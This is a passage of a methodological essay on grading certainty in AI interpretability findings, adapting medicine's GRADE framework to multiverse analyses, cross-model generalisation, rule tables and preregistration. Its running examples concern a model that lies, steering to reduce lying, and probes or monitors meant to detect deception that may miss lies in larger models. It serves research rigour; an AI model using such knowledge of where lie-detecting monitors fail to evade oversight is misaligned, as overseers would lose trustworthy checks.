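An effect can exceed every null control and still come from only one analysis of one model. Another competent team might have scored the salesman's lies differently or steered at layer 18, and the company that wants to use the result may run a much larger model. GRADE covers these doubts under inconsistency (unexplained disagreement between studies) and indirectness (a mismatch between the evidence and the question). A team with only one experiment can look for disagreement by repeating the analysis in other defensible ways and on other models.

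### Disagreement between analyses

Mahale (2026) ran this check on circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would give the same explanation. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

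To find a circuit, an analyst has to choose how to rank the model's connections, what to put in place of the ones removed, and which altered prompts supply the replacement values. They must also choose how to score the circuit, what score is good enough, how to word the prompts, and which sample of prompts to use. Mahale took every option for these seven choices from published software and combined them into 18,480 analyses. One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 52% of those, no circuit met the required score, so 7,561 analyses produced a circuit that did.

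A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many of the model's parts it involves (few, a moderate number or many). The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If *n*ᵢ of the *N* analyses give statement *i*, it is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

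The rate is 0 if all the analyses agree and about 0.89 if they divide equally among nine statements, the number that appeared here. Mahale had preregistered that the explanation would count as unstable if the rate exceeded 0.20. The observed rate was 0.73 (interval 0.72 to 0.74). The most common statement, "early layers, many parts", came from 41% of the analyses, while the loosest of three preregistered standards required 80%. The second most common, "late layers, few parts", came from 28%.

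The 0.20 limit on the flip rate is stricter than the 80% limit on the most common statement's share. If 85% of analyses gave one statement and 15% gave another, the most common statement would meet the 80% standard, but the flip rate would be 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.26, which is too high. A team using this test should decide beforehand which measure sets the grade. The most common statement's share is easier to explain to readers.

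| What all analyses have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 0.73 |
| The sample of prompts | 0.73 |
| The replacement for removed connections | 0.70 |
| The method of scoring circuits | 0.59 |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 0.27 |

Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, so collecting more data would not have helped. Circuit size mattered most. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. The ten most important connections can lie mainly in late layers while the 10,000 that together reproduce the behaviour lie mainly in early ones, so much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Reviewers using GRADE don't mark evidence down for differences they can explain, and a team could similarly report small and large circuits as separate findings.

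The figure of 0.27 still overstates how stable the explanations are. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, but any random selection of that many connections also gives only one statement, because it touches every part of the model. Without these circuits, the flip rate at fixed size is about 0.45, calculated from Mahale's counts. The counts also imply that most of the analyses behind the most common statement kept at least 5,000 connections, so even the 41% is weak evidence of agreement about the mechanism.

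The circuits' agreement on individual prompts was barely better than chance (κ = 0.015), whereas different descriptions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts. At a fixed size, the circuits had a flip rate of 0.27, against 0.42 for random selections of connections, so they weren't arbitrary. The study covers one old, small model and one task, and Mahale has registered a replication on a second model but not yet run it. The study also covers only circuits, and the effects of steering may vary less from one analysis to another.

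### Whether every analysis deserves equal weight

The flip rate gives every surviving analysis the same weight, which may not be what anyone would choose. One of the four scoring methods kept nearly all its circuits, while the other three lost between 63% and 78% of theirs. As a result, the one method supplied 52% of the final analyses instead of the planned 25%. Mahale reports this imbalance but doesn't adjust for it. The imbalance can't explain the whole result, because the flip rate is still 0.59 when both analyses use the same scoring method.

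A broader objection is that published options are not all equally good. Social scientists call a set of alternative analyses a "multiverse", and Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that it should contain only alternatives that nobody has grounds to rank. If one option is clearly better, analysts should use it. If they can't tell whether one is better, they should treat the comparison as exploratory. If there are five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the other 31 may hide a real effect.

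Pooling different analyses can mislead, as research on whether union membership raises wages shows. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, combined analyses that adjusted for different sets of background variables. One in five gave a negative effect, and the average effect was only 1.05 times its total uncertainty, below the conventional standard of 2. The main dispute was whether to adjust for occupation. Analysts should adjust for it if it affects both union membership and pay, but if joining a union changes a worker's occupation, adjusting removes part of the effect they want to measure. Okubo wrote down seven rival accounts of how the variables affect one another. Six allowed an estimate, and the effect was positive and statistically significant under each of them.

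Someone still has to decide which analyses are justified. Okubo describes a dispute in political science in which Auspurg applied explicit rules to 92,160 analyses by Ganslmeier and Vlandas and kept 1,152. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Okubo thinks each side is right about the other's weakness. Anyone can check a rule about samples or measurements, but no one can tell from the data whether a variable is a cause or a consequence.

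Experiments on model internals have the same difficulty. Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average value are both common forms of ablation, but they test the model's behavior in two different abnormal states. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tested circuits in GPT-2 small, found that results depended on which interventions the researchers sampled. A claim should therefore state which intervention was used, and an average across several kinds may not be useful to anyone.

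For the salesman, the team could list the alternatives before the experiment, with a reason for each. Two wordings of the buyer's question are probably interchangeable. Human judges who read the whole reply are better than a program that searches for the word "no", so the program should be left out. Steering at layer 10 instead of 20 tests a different claim and needs its own results. The team could then lower the certainty by one level for inconsistency if fewer than 80% of the remaining analyses support the claim. It should publish the estimates as well as the verdicts, because reductions of 9 and 11 points are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of a 10-point threshold.

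The 80% figure is a convention. A team that wants a stable result can still choose alternatives that are bound to agree, so outsiders could propose some of them. Screening for quality won't remove all disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents reanalysed ten published papers, and for every paper, an analysis that overturned the conclusion had passed an independent check.

### Prediction on fresh networks

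Different analyses of one model can agree on a finding that holds only for that model. *FlyHack* (2026) examined a set of trained networks whose connections follow the wiring diagram of the fruit fly's visual system, and found that the circuits still differed from one network to another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that training runs with the same recipe can end with different mechanisms, and that a single run can switch back and forth between them while its accuracy stays the same. So even if a new version of a model scores the same as the old one on the usual tests, a safety team can't assume that a monitor will still work on it.

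One remedy is to predict what will happen in networks that nobody has examined. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Bugaud tried it on Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that read their input one item at a time and update a short list of numbers after each. The proposed mechanism was that some of those numbers don't depend on the input.

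In the prediction stage, researchers derive a test from the mechanism and preregister it before they generate the test data. Bugaud applied such a test to 300 new networks. It separated positive from negative cases with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the preregistered cut-off, the test flagged 92.0% of the positives, and 97.8% of the networks it flagged were true positives. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their preregistered thresholds.

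Reporting the 13 hypotheses that failed lets readers judge the two that passed. If all 15 were false and independent, and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least two would pass in about 17% of studies. The actual thresholds may have been much stricter, but a hypothesis that passes still needs further testing.

Some of this checking happens in the intervention stage, when researchers edit the network's weights or hold part of its state at a fixed value, vary the strength of the change, and run controls for other explanations. All 393 of Bugaud's edits to the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour.

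For validation, researchers freeze every setting and test whether the claim holds under conditions unlike the original ones. The claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. If the cases were independent, this result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

The result is impressive for its subject, but these networks are tiny. Bugaud's companion paper, *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, checked networks with up to 70 hidden units and at most 4,900 recurrent weights on simple patterns in strings of symbols. A large chat model has billions of weights, so a 12.5-fold increase closes little of the gap. Training 300 fresh copies of a chat model is also infeasible. The salesman's team could preregister a prediction for 300 new conversations, but that would test the claim on new inputs, not new models. To test it on new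 models, the team would have to use the few that exist, such as later versions or models from other developers.

### From a small model to a frontier model

Much safety research uses small open models, or models that researchers have trained to misbehave, but readers want to know about frontier models, the most capable ones. Medicine faces a similar gap between animals and patients. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* (Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues, 2018) adapted GRADE to preclinical animal studies, which come before trials in people. In this version, indirectness includes how far a result in animals carries over to patients.

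Reviewers have applied the adaptation unevenly. *Efficacy of Dang Gui Shao Yao San in treating vascular dementia* starts animal evidence at high certainty, does not mark it down for indirectness, and rates most outcomes moderate. *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents* starts at low, marks the evidence down for using "rodent models of human performance" and for other faults, and ends at very low. If the low start already reflects the difference between species, marking the evidence down for using rodents counts the same doubt twice. *Marine-Derived Natural Compounds in Respiratory Diseases* treats all animal evidence as inherently indirect.

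A moderate rating is reasonable for the claim that the herbal medicine works in animals, but too generous for the claim that it helps patients. AI researchers could avoid this confusion by giving two ratings, one for the model they tested and one for the model the reader cares about. The claim about layer 20 might be rated moderate for an open model with 8 billion parameters and very low for a frontier model.

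It is harder to say how many levels the second rating should lose. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 5% of the therapies tested in animals were approved for use in people. This rate understates how often animal results hold in people, by an unclear amount, because some therapies are never tested in people. A deduction based on the rate alone would be very large. In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of acute injuries, only 20% led to human trials of the same or a related use. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical results to classify, three were new drugs approved for the use tested, four more were successes with caveats, and 29 had approval for some other use. To set a deduction for small models, AI researchers would need to count how often findings hold when someone repeats them on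 larger ones.

Results already described give reason for caution about generalising from one model to another. In Eftekharizadeh's study of two models from the Llama 3.2 family, the smaller passed the test for using the expert's cue and the larger failed. Heap and colleagues could separate trained from randomised networks more clearly in their smallest model than in their largest.

A team that trains a model to lie on command knows when the model is lying, so it can use the model to check whether a probe can detect lies at all. But such training may store the lying in one direction that is easy to find, while lying that arises in ordinary training may be spread across many directions. Success on the trained model therefore shows that the probe can work, but is little help in estimating how often it would miss a lie in a frontier model.

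The best way to justify extending a result to a frontier model is to repeat the experiment on that model, which a company that holds the weights can usually do. Outside researchers without access could preregister a prediction and ask the company to test it.

If the model of interest hasn't been tested directly, results from models of several sizes are better than results from one. Suppose steering lowers the rate of lying by 16, 14, 12, 15 and 3 percentage points in five models. The average reduction is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.5 to 18.5. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a sixth model of the same kind would probably lie, runs from −4 to 28, so steering could increase lying in that model. *Preclinical effects of naringin on bone outcomes in animal models of osteoporosis*, an animal review with criteria fixed beforehand, lists a prediction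 interval that crosses zero as one sign of serious inconsistency. The same rule would suit claims about untested models. Even a narrow prediction interval is reliable only if the new model resembles the old ones, and a frontier model may not. If the effect shrinks steadily as models grow, the average is misleading and the team should report the trend.

An argument that the small and large models share a mechanism can help, for example if they have the same architecture and similar training. But as with the covid-19 antibodies, it can't replace a direct test, because training runs with the same recipe can reach the same accuracy by different mechanisms.

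### Two papers that disagreed about one behaviour

Conflicts between published findings can go unresolved for years. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers (Chughtai et al., 2023; Stander et al., 2024) that explained the same behaviour in a neural network by different mechanisms. Both appeared credible. A third paper, published in 2025, brought both into one framework and found that each was partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

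Under GRADE, the evidence from either of the first two papers alone would not have lost a level for inconsistency. The combined evidence would have lost one, and the third paper might have restored it by explaining why their results differed. A grade for a finding about model internals therefore needs a date and has to be revised when new results appear.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. They also want auditors to track which earlier results each claim depends on. If later work showed that the probe at layer 20 detects sales talk, everyone who had built a monitor on it could find out. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's value depends on people using it.

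They cite GRADE as a precedent for shared guidelines, and their examples of such guidelines include testing against random models and trying several sets of prompts. But they don't want the guidelines to become "definitive checklists of correctness", because a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. They also expect the guidelines to change as researchers learn more. Researchers can allow for this and still set rules in advance if they keep each rule fixed for its experiment and revise it only for later ones.

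## Combining the results into a grade: fixed rules or judgment

After a team measures an effect, runs controls and repeats the analysis, it has several results, but a reader deciding whether to build on the finding usually wants one grade. The team can combine the results with a rule it wrote beforehand, or raters can weigh them and choose a grade. Berkman's medical reviewers agreed on most of the separate domains but barely agreed on the overall grade.

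### A draft rule table and a worked grade

The table below is an illustration, and nobody has checked whether grades assigned with it predict anything. Evidence starts at high and loses levels for each shortfall, down to a minimum of very low. The rungs refer to the causal ladder, and *R* is the null control's effect as a share of the real effect.

| Rule | No deduction | One level down | Two levels down |
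|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Same rung as the claim | does not apply | One rung below the claim |
| Effect size | Whole interval above the threshold | Estimate above the threshold, but the interval includes it | Estimate below the threshold |
| Null control | Upper bound of *R* below 0.50 | does not apply | Upper bound of *R* 0.50 or more |
| Side effects | Data rule out a loss of more than 3 points on every listed ability | Data do not rule it out | Estimated loss exceeds 3 points |
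| Robustness | At least 80% of the listed analyses support the claim | 50% to 79% do | Fewer than 50% do |
| Replication | Whole interval above the threshold in a second model | No second model tested, or an effect there that may be below the threshold | No detectable effect in the second model, or the opposite effect |

In an invented example, researchers steer a model along a direction, and its rate of false statements rises by 18 percentage points (interval 14 to 22), against a threshold of 10. Steering along a direction fitted to scrambled labels raises the rate by 6 points, so *R* is 0.33, with an upper bound of 0.46. In a second model, steering along the equivalent direction raises the rate by 7 points (2 to 12). Suppose also that accuracy on the listed abilities falls by 1 point (0 to 2), and that 17 of 20 alternative analyses support the claim.

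| Rule | Result | Levels lost | Levels lost if the control gives 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Steering, for a causal claim | 0 | 0 |
| Effect size | 18 points (14 to 22) | 0 | 0 |
| Null control | *R* = 0.33, upper bound 0.46 | 0 | 2 (*R* = 0.42, upper bound 0.53) |
| Side effects | Loss of 1 point (0 to 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness | 17 of 20 analyses (85%) | 0 | 0 |
| Replication | 7 points (2 to 12) | 1 | 1 |
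| **Grade** | | **Moderate** | **Very low** |

With a control effect of 6 points, the finding loses a level only for replication. Steering does affect the second model, since its interval excludes zero, but the data don't show that the effect reaches 10 points. The moderate grade applies to the first model. A separate grade for the second model could be low at best, because 7 points is below the threshold.

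The grade is sensitive to small changes in the control's effect. In the last column, that effect grows by 1.5 points, which is less than the 4-point margin of error on the main result, and the grade falls from moderate to very low. If the upper bound rises steadily between the two cases, it reaches 0.50 when the control's effect is about 6.9 points. Near that point, one more false statement in a control run of 1,000 conversations could lower the grade by two levels.

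### The case against mechanical rules

Few raters would change their minds over one false statement in a thousand. The team could soften the rule by taking off one level when *R* is below 0.50 but its upper bound isn't, and two levels only when *R* reaches 0.50. The finding with the larger control effect would then be rated low. But this replaces one large drop in the grade with two smaller ones, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

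The cut-offs are also arbitrary, a complaint Mercuri and colleagues made about GRADE's. In *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision, and ignoring the continuum* (2026), Eachempati, writing with Guyatt, uses four meta-analyses to show how raters go wrong. In two of them, lowering the rating for inconsistency wasn't justified, although I² was high and many reviewers would have lowered it for that reason. The studies' estimates were similar, their confidence intervals overlapped, and the estimates all lay on the same side of the threshold.

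I² is an even worse guide for AI experiments, because it rises as measurements become more precise. For two results with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂,

*Q* = (difference)² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) and *I*² = 1 − 1/*Q*,

or zero if *Q* is below 1. Suppose steering has an effect of 12 points in one model and 14 in another. If each standard error is 2 points, *Q* is 0.5 and I² is zero. If the team runs 16 times as many conversations, the standard errors fall to 0.5, *Q* rises to 8 and I² to 88%. Hartling's raters usually called results inconsistent above 50%, so they would have marked this finding down for having more data, though both effects are above the 10-point threshold.

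This problem arose in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which used twelve open models to run groups of AI agents through games from published experiments on people. I² between models was 100% on four of the five main outcomes because repeated runs of the same model hardly differed. Bin Tareaf therefore calls I² uninformative and reports how far apart the models' averages were. Researchers can also improve the rule instead of abandoning it. Sousa Pinto (2025) offers two indices that measure inconsistency relative to decision thresholds, so results of 12 and 14 points should count as agreeing when the threshold is 10.

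In Eachempati's other two examples, the trials had too few participants to detect a 25% reduction in risk, so the evidence lost a level for imprecision. One of them, a comparison of malaria drugs, had enough to detect a 30% reduction. Changing the assumption from 25% to 30% cuts the required sample by about a third, and the data don't determine which figure is right. Eachempati recommends stating where a concern lies on a continuum, which in this case was at the lower end of "serious". The invented finding could similarly carry the note "moderate, close to the limit on the null control".

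Fixed rules can also lower a grade several times for the same fault. With a fifth as many conversations, the intervals in the invented finding would be about 2.2 times as wide. The interval for the main effect would run from 9 to 27 points, which would lower the grade by one level, and the upper bound of *R* would rise to about 0.6, which would lower it by two more. With the deduction for replication, the evidence would be graded very low, mostly because the team ran too few conversations.

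CINeMA, a web application for rating network meta-analyses (Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues, 2020), has the same difficulty. Its rules assign "no concerns", "some concerns" or "major concerns" in each of six domains. One way to combine these into a grade is to start at high and take off one level for each domain with some concerns and two for each with major concerns. A comparison of the antidepressants citalopram and venlafaxine had some concerns about imprecision, some about variation between trials, and major concerns about disagreement between direct and indirect evidence. Subtracting this way would take off four levels, but the scale has only three below high. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues take off two because the three problems are connected, so they rate the evidence low instead of very low.

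One way to avoid counting the same fault twice is to judge related domains with a single rule. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains* (2024) uses the prediction interval for both, since it widens when there is too little data and when studies disagree. The results agreed only moderately with separate judgments of the two domains. Some disagreement is expected if separate judgments count a fault twice, but the level of agreement doesn't show which approach is better.

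A more serious weakness is that a rule can't account for a flaw nobody foresaw. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents met in random pairs and proposed names from a list of ten until nearly all pairs matched. Six models settled on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point the software could detect agreement. In the five models with detailed records, all of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one.

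But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and when the software couldn't read a reply, it substituted the first name. Once each agent had its own order, the five models still agreed on a name but needed 75 to 129 interactions. The study had checked for order effects in another game, where swapping two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points, but it hadn't shuffled the names. Bin Tareaf noticed the problem only by checking transcripts. Eftekharizadeh's smallest model likewise passed every rule even though the control edits were much smaller than the real ones.

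Finally, researchers can design their experiments to get a better grade under fixed rules. Under the draft table, a team loses one level if it never tests a second model, but two if it tests one and finds no effect. A team that cares mainly about its grade therefore has an incentive not to test a second model. Deducting two levels in both cases would remove that incentive, but most first reports would then be rated low at best.

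### What fixed rules gain

Judgment also creates sharp cutoffs, because a rater with four levels must draw a line between moderate and low. That line is harder to see, and it may differ between raters or move when a rater wants the finding to be true. With a written rule, a reader can see that the invented finding missed the limit by 0.03 and decide how much that matters. The rule also prevents a team that has spent months on a steering method from deciding afterwards that 0.53 is close enough.

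The clearest evidence that rules increase consistency comes from SAQAT, a rule-based version of GRADE described in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015). A rater answers a checklist, and a network of linked probabilities turns the answers into ratings for five domains and then an overall grade. Two researchers who used SAQAT independently on the same meta-analyses agreed substantially on the grade (κ = 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.93).

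The raters agreed perfectly on risk of bias, although they agreed only moderately or poorly on some of the questions behind that rating. They also agreed well on indirectness, despite disagreeing widely about whether the studies' patients and treatments matched the research question. The indirectness rating depended mostly on whether the studies measured a stand-in for the outcome that mattered. The rules produced agreement partly by giving little weight to the questions on which raters disagreed, which is a drawback if those questions are important.

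Agreement with an expert was much worse. One researcher used SAQAT on 15 Cochrane reviews while an experienced member of the GRADE working group rated them in the usual way. Their overall grades differed in 12 of the 15 reviews (κ = 0.11), and SAQAT was stricter in nine of those. Llewellyn and colleagues then gave less weight to disagreement between studies and began marking evidence down when a trial's reporting was unclear. After these changes, the grades differed in seven reviews and κ rose to 0.35 (interval −0.09 to 0.87). They adjusted the rules and measured the improvement on the same 15 reviews, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

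Part of the remaining difference arose because the expert ignored any flaw too minor to lower the grade by a level, while SAQAT added up the probabilities that such flaws were problems. A finding with five slight weaknesses could therefore receive a poor grade from SAQAT and a good one from the expert. Adding the probabilities is reasonable if the weaknesses are independent, but if they share a cause, it again counts the same problem more than once.

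Rules don't guarantee agreement either. In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi's assessors applied both GRADE and CINeMA. Agreement between CINeMA users ranged from 0.73 for one set of trials to 0.02 for a set on stroke prevention, while the lowest agreement between GRADE users was 0.49. CINeMA users must still judge each study's bias and relevance and can set some of the rules, so small differences between users may spread through a large network of trials. The two approaches gave identical ratings for the simplest network, but their agreement fell to 0.42 for the stroke trials. *The GRADE Working Group and CINeMA approaches provided inconsistent certainty of evidence* reports a similar disagreement between the two approaches on opioids for chronic pain.

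Speed is a more reliable advantage, at least for large bodies of evidence. The median time per network was at most 330 minutes with CINeMA and up to 481 with GRADE. *A guide and pragmatic considerations for applying GRADE to network meta-analysis*, by Izcovich, Chu and colleagues, also recommends setting rules and automating steps to reduce the work. But raters may understand less of what they are doing. For *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (2026), Battain, Lamiani and colleagues surveyed the 13 assessors from Minozzi's study. They found CINeMA quick, but some couldn't explain its results or tell whether they were correct. They found GRADE slow and subjective, but working through it by hand helped them follow the reasoning.

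The complaint about arbitrary weights has a partial answer in genetics, where laboratories decide whether a variant in a patient's DNA causes disease. A points version of the 2015 guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology gives 1 point for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. Evidence that the variant is harmless subtracts points. A total of 0 to 5 means "uncertain", 6 to 9 "likely pathogenic" and 10 or more "pathogenic".

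Each point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by about 2.08. If the probability is 10% before considering the evidence, five points raise it to about 81% and six to about 90%. The sixth point still changes the label from "uncertain" to "likely pathogenic", but a doctor can see how much it changes the probability. The draft table can't provide similar probabilities, because nobody knows how much a failed scrambled-label control lowers the odds that a finding will replicate.

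### Graded schemes already tried on AI

Bin Tareaf's study also grades claims about groups of AI agents, on a ladder with three tiers:

- **Tier 1, exploratory:** the claim holds in at least one model under the basic set-up.
- **Tier 2, robust:** the effect also keeps the direction seen in people in at least 80% of altered set-ups, in at least three families of models. It must not reverse when the payoffs change so that the familiar result no longer pays.
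- **Tier 3, transferable:** the result also matches human levels within a margin fixed in advance, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in human experiments.

A finding can't make up for weakness on one condition with strength on another. For example, in a game about contributing to a shared pool, first-round contributions matched human levels in eight of 11 models, but the finding stayed in Tier 1. After 9,115 runs, only the formation of naming conventions had reached Tier 2, and no finding had reached Tier 3.

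Even the Tier 2 result depends on how model families are counted. Exactly three met the condition: Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The two Qwen families are successive generations from the same company, and if they count as one, the finding drops to Tier 1. The condition on payoffs is also doubtful here. Conventions survived when the game rewarded agents for choosing different names, and the rule counts this as a success. But agents that keep matching under those payoffs may be following a memorised script, which the change in payoffs is supposed to reveal. The plan that Bin Tareaf deposited before the runs fixed the margins for matching human results but didn't include the ladder.

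*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well developers have built an AI agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. It scores 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that has gone on too long. Each capability receives a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate mark for the strength of the evidence, which ranges from documentation alone to independent testing. Separate marks would also help in grading experiments on model internals, because they would distinguish a large effect measured once from a modest effect that three teams have confirmed.

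An agent's ratings add up to a score that can earn it up to seven "stripes", but minimum requirements limit how many it receives. If nobody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs, it can't get more than two, however high its score. Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation. Seventeen received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 remained undetermined because the language models that judged them lacked the necessary files. The minimum requirements decided the levels, so a team designing a scheme should probably spend more effort on them than on the weights in the score.

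When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw. A scheme therefore has to fix what the judges will read as well as how their ratings are combined. Naik and colleagues revised the scheme after seeing their first results, and they have not yet tested whether its levels predict anything.

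Their "undetermined" category would be a useful addition to the draft table. It lets a grader report a range when nobody has checked a requirement, which distinguishes a missing test from a failed one. In the invented finding, nobody ran a scrambled-label control on the second model. The evidence would be rated low if the control passed and very low if it failed, so the grader would report "very low to low".

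The closest use of GRADE itself is a review of model routing, which means choosing the part of a network, the model or the agent that handles each request. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,289 studies and adapted GRADE's five domains to rate the certainty of eight findings. They rated one moderate, three low and four very low. The moderate rating went to the descriptive finding that most routers pick a few options outright instead of blending many. Every finding about which method performs better was rated low or very low, mainly because studies had chosen their own baselines and 38% of the comparisons were at high risk of bias.

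Readers can check the arithmetic because Mai and colleagues publish the reasons for their ratings. They write in their methods section that comparisons between types of router start at low, but in the caption of their results table they write that ratings start at high and lose one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the caption. For example, a comparison of ways to route individual tokens is rated low, with concerns about risk of bias and indirectness. If it had started at low, it would have ended at very low. Mai and colleagues also describe their confidence in the failure modes reported by studies as moderate in the text, but rate it low in the table.

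These slips in a very large review don't change its general message that the comparative evidence is weak. But readers could find the inconsistency only because the review lists its concerns and how they affect the rating, instead of giving only a single overall judgment.

### Rules as a ceiling

A compromise is to let the rules set the highest grade a finding can receive and allow raters to lower it, provided they record a reason that appears beside the grade. Suppose a rater reads the steered model's answers in the invented finding and sees that most of the extra false statements are arithmetic errors. The rules allow a grade of moderate, but the rater could change it to low and write that the direction may reduce competence instead of honesty. This would also have given Bin Tareaf a way to act on the transcripts without rewriting the rules.

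Raters couldn't raise a grade above the ceiling, because researchers usually have more reason to want their finding believed than doubted. In the version with a control effect of 7.5 points, a rater might reasonably think "very low" too harsh. The rater could record this opinion in the log, but the grade would stay the same. The ceiling also restricts a company that wants to report that its model has no hidden tendency to deceive, because it limits certainty in null results as well as positive ones. The drawback is that a badly chosen cut-off can keep a good finding's grade too low until the next study, which can use a better cut-off.

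AgentStripes already has parts of this arrangement. Its minimum requirements cap the rating, and developers can dispute any rating. The report includes both the dispute and the assessor's response. CINeMA gives raters more freedom. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues let them override at least one rule case by case and warn them not to rely "naively" on the programmed rules.

The GRADE working group is also moving towards rules with human oversight. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an automated tool meant to support human raters rather than replace them by applying decision rules drawn from official guidance. The team is evaluating a first version and hasn't yet sought the working group's formal approval.

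The best test of such a hybrid so far comes from *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026). Rules proposed ratings for 374 direct comparisons of treatments, and two raters could confirm or change each one. In the 292 comparisons with only one study, the raters' final judgment always matched the proposal. In the other 82, their overall grade matched the proposed one 96% of the time.

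This could mean that the rules were good, but the raters saw each proposal before giving their own judgment, and people often accept a suggestion that looks reasonable. The raters never departed from the rules in the single-study comparisons, which are the closest to a typical experiment on model internals. Overrides might also be rare because assessors have trouble explaining the output, as Battain's did with CINeMA.

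In a hybrid system for grading AI experiments, fixed rules could propose a maximum grade that raters can lower. A team could test whether the proposal influences raters by randomly choosing which of them see it before grading. If raters who grade without seeing it lower far more findings than those who see it, the proposal is influencing them. The team should also record which findings raters lowered, why, and whether the results held up when others repeated the experiments. If the lowered findings fail no more often than others with the same maximum grade, the raters' changes are adding noise. If they fail more often, the team can use the recorded reasons to decide which rules to add.

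## Fixing the rules before the data are seen

A ceiling on the grade restrains a team only if the team can't change it after seeing the results. Preregistration makes such a change visible. Researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan in a dated, unalterable form before they see the data, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. The comparison can expose p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result) and hypotheses that were suggested by the data but presented as though they had come first.

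### What a plan has to fix

A plan for the salesman experiment might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan | What the team could do if it left the item open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In this version of the model, subtracting *v* at layer 20 lowers the rate of lying | Report layer 18 because it worked better |
| Thresholds | A fall of at least 10 points counts, and a 90% interval within ±10 points is negligible | Set the threshold just below the result |
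| Controls | Scrambled labels and random directions, with the upper bound of *R* below 0.50 for each | Leave out the control that failed |
| Exclusions | Rerun an unreadable reply once, then count it as a lie | Treat unreadable replies in whichever way helps |
| Stopping rule | 1,000 conversations per condition, with no test before the last | Stop as soon as the result looks good |
| Grading table | Every cut-off and deduction | Soften a deduction |
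| Overrides | Raters may lower the grade and must give a reason | Raise the grade |

Exclusions can decide the result. If steering turns 50 of 1,000 replies into gibberish and 160 of the rest are lies, counting gibberish as truthful gives a lying rate of 16% and counting it as lying gives 21%, a difference equal to half the threshold.

The stopping rule matters because every look at the data is another chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, a team that tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of reporting one. A team can look early if its plan sets a stricter significance threshold for each look.

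### Ways of locking the plan

A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, stores a timestamped copy of the plan. Registration also leaves a record of studies that are never published, which let investigators count the unpublished antidepressant trials.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. A team can therefore publish a hash of its plan while keeping the plan private. When the team releases the plan with the results, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show when it was published, so someone outside the team has to record the date. A team could also hash ten plans and reveal only the one that matched the results, unless it has to list every hash.

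For predictive work, such as training a probe, researchers can set aside test data and use them only once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose registering twice. Researchers register the question, outcome, data split, measure of success and baselines before training, then the trained model and its settings before testing.

Registering before training matters because the way researchers frame a problem can determine the result. Hofman and colleagues cite work on predicting how far social media posts spread. Models were close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would receive at least 10 reposts, because few posts do, but those that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could publish only the more impressive result without misusing the test data.

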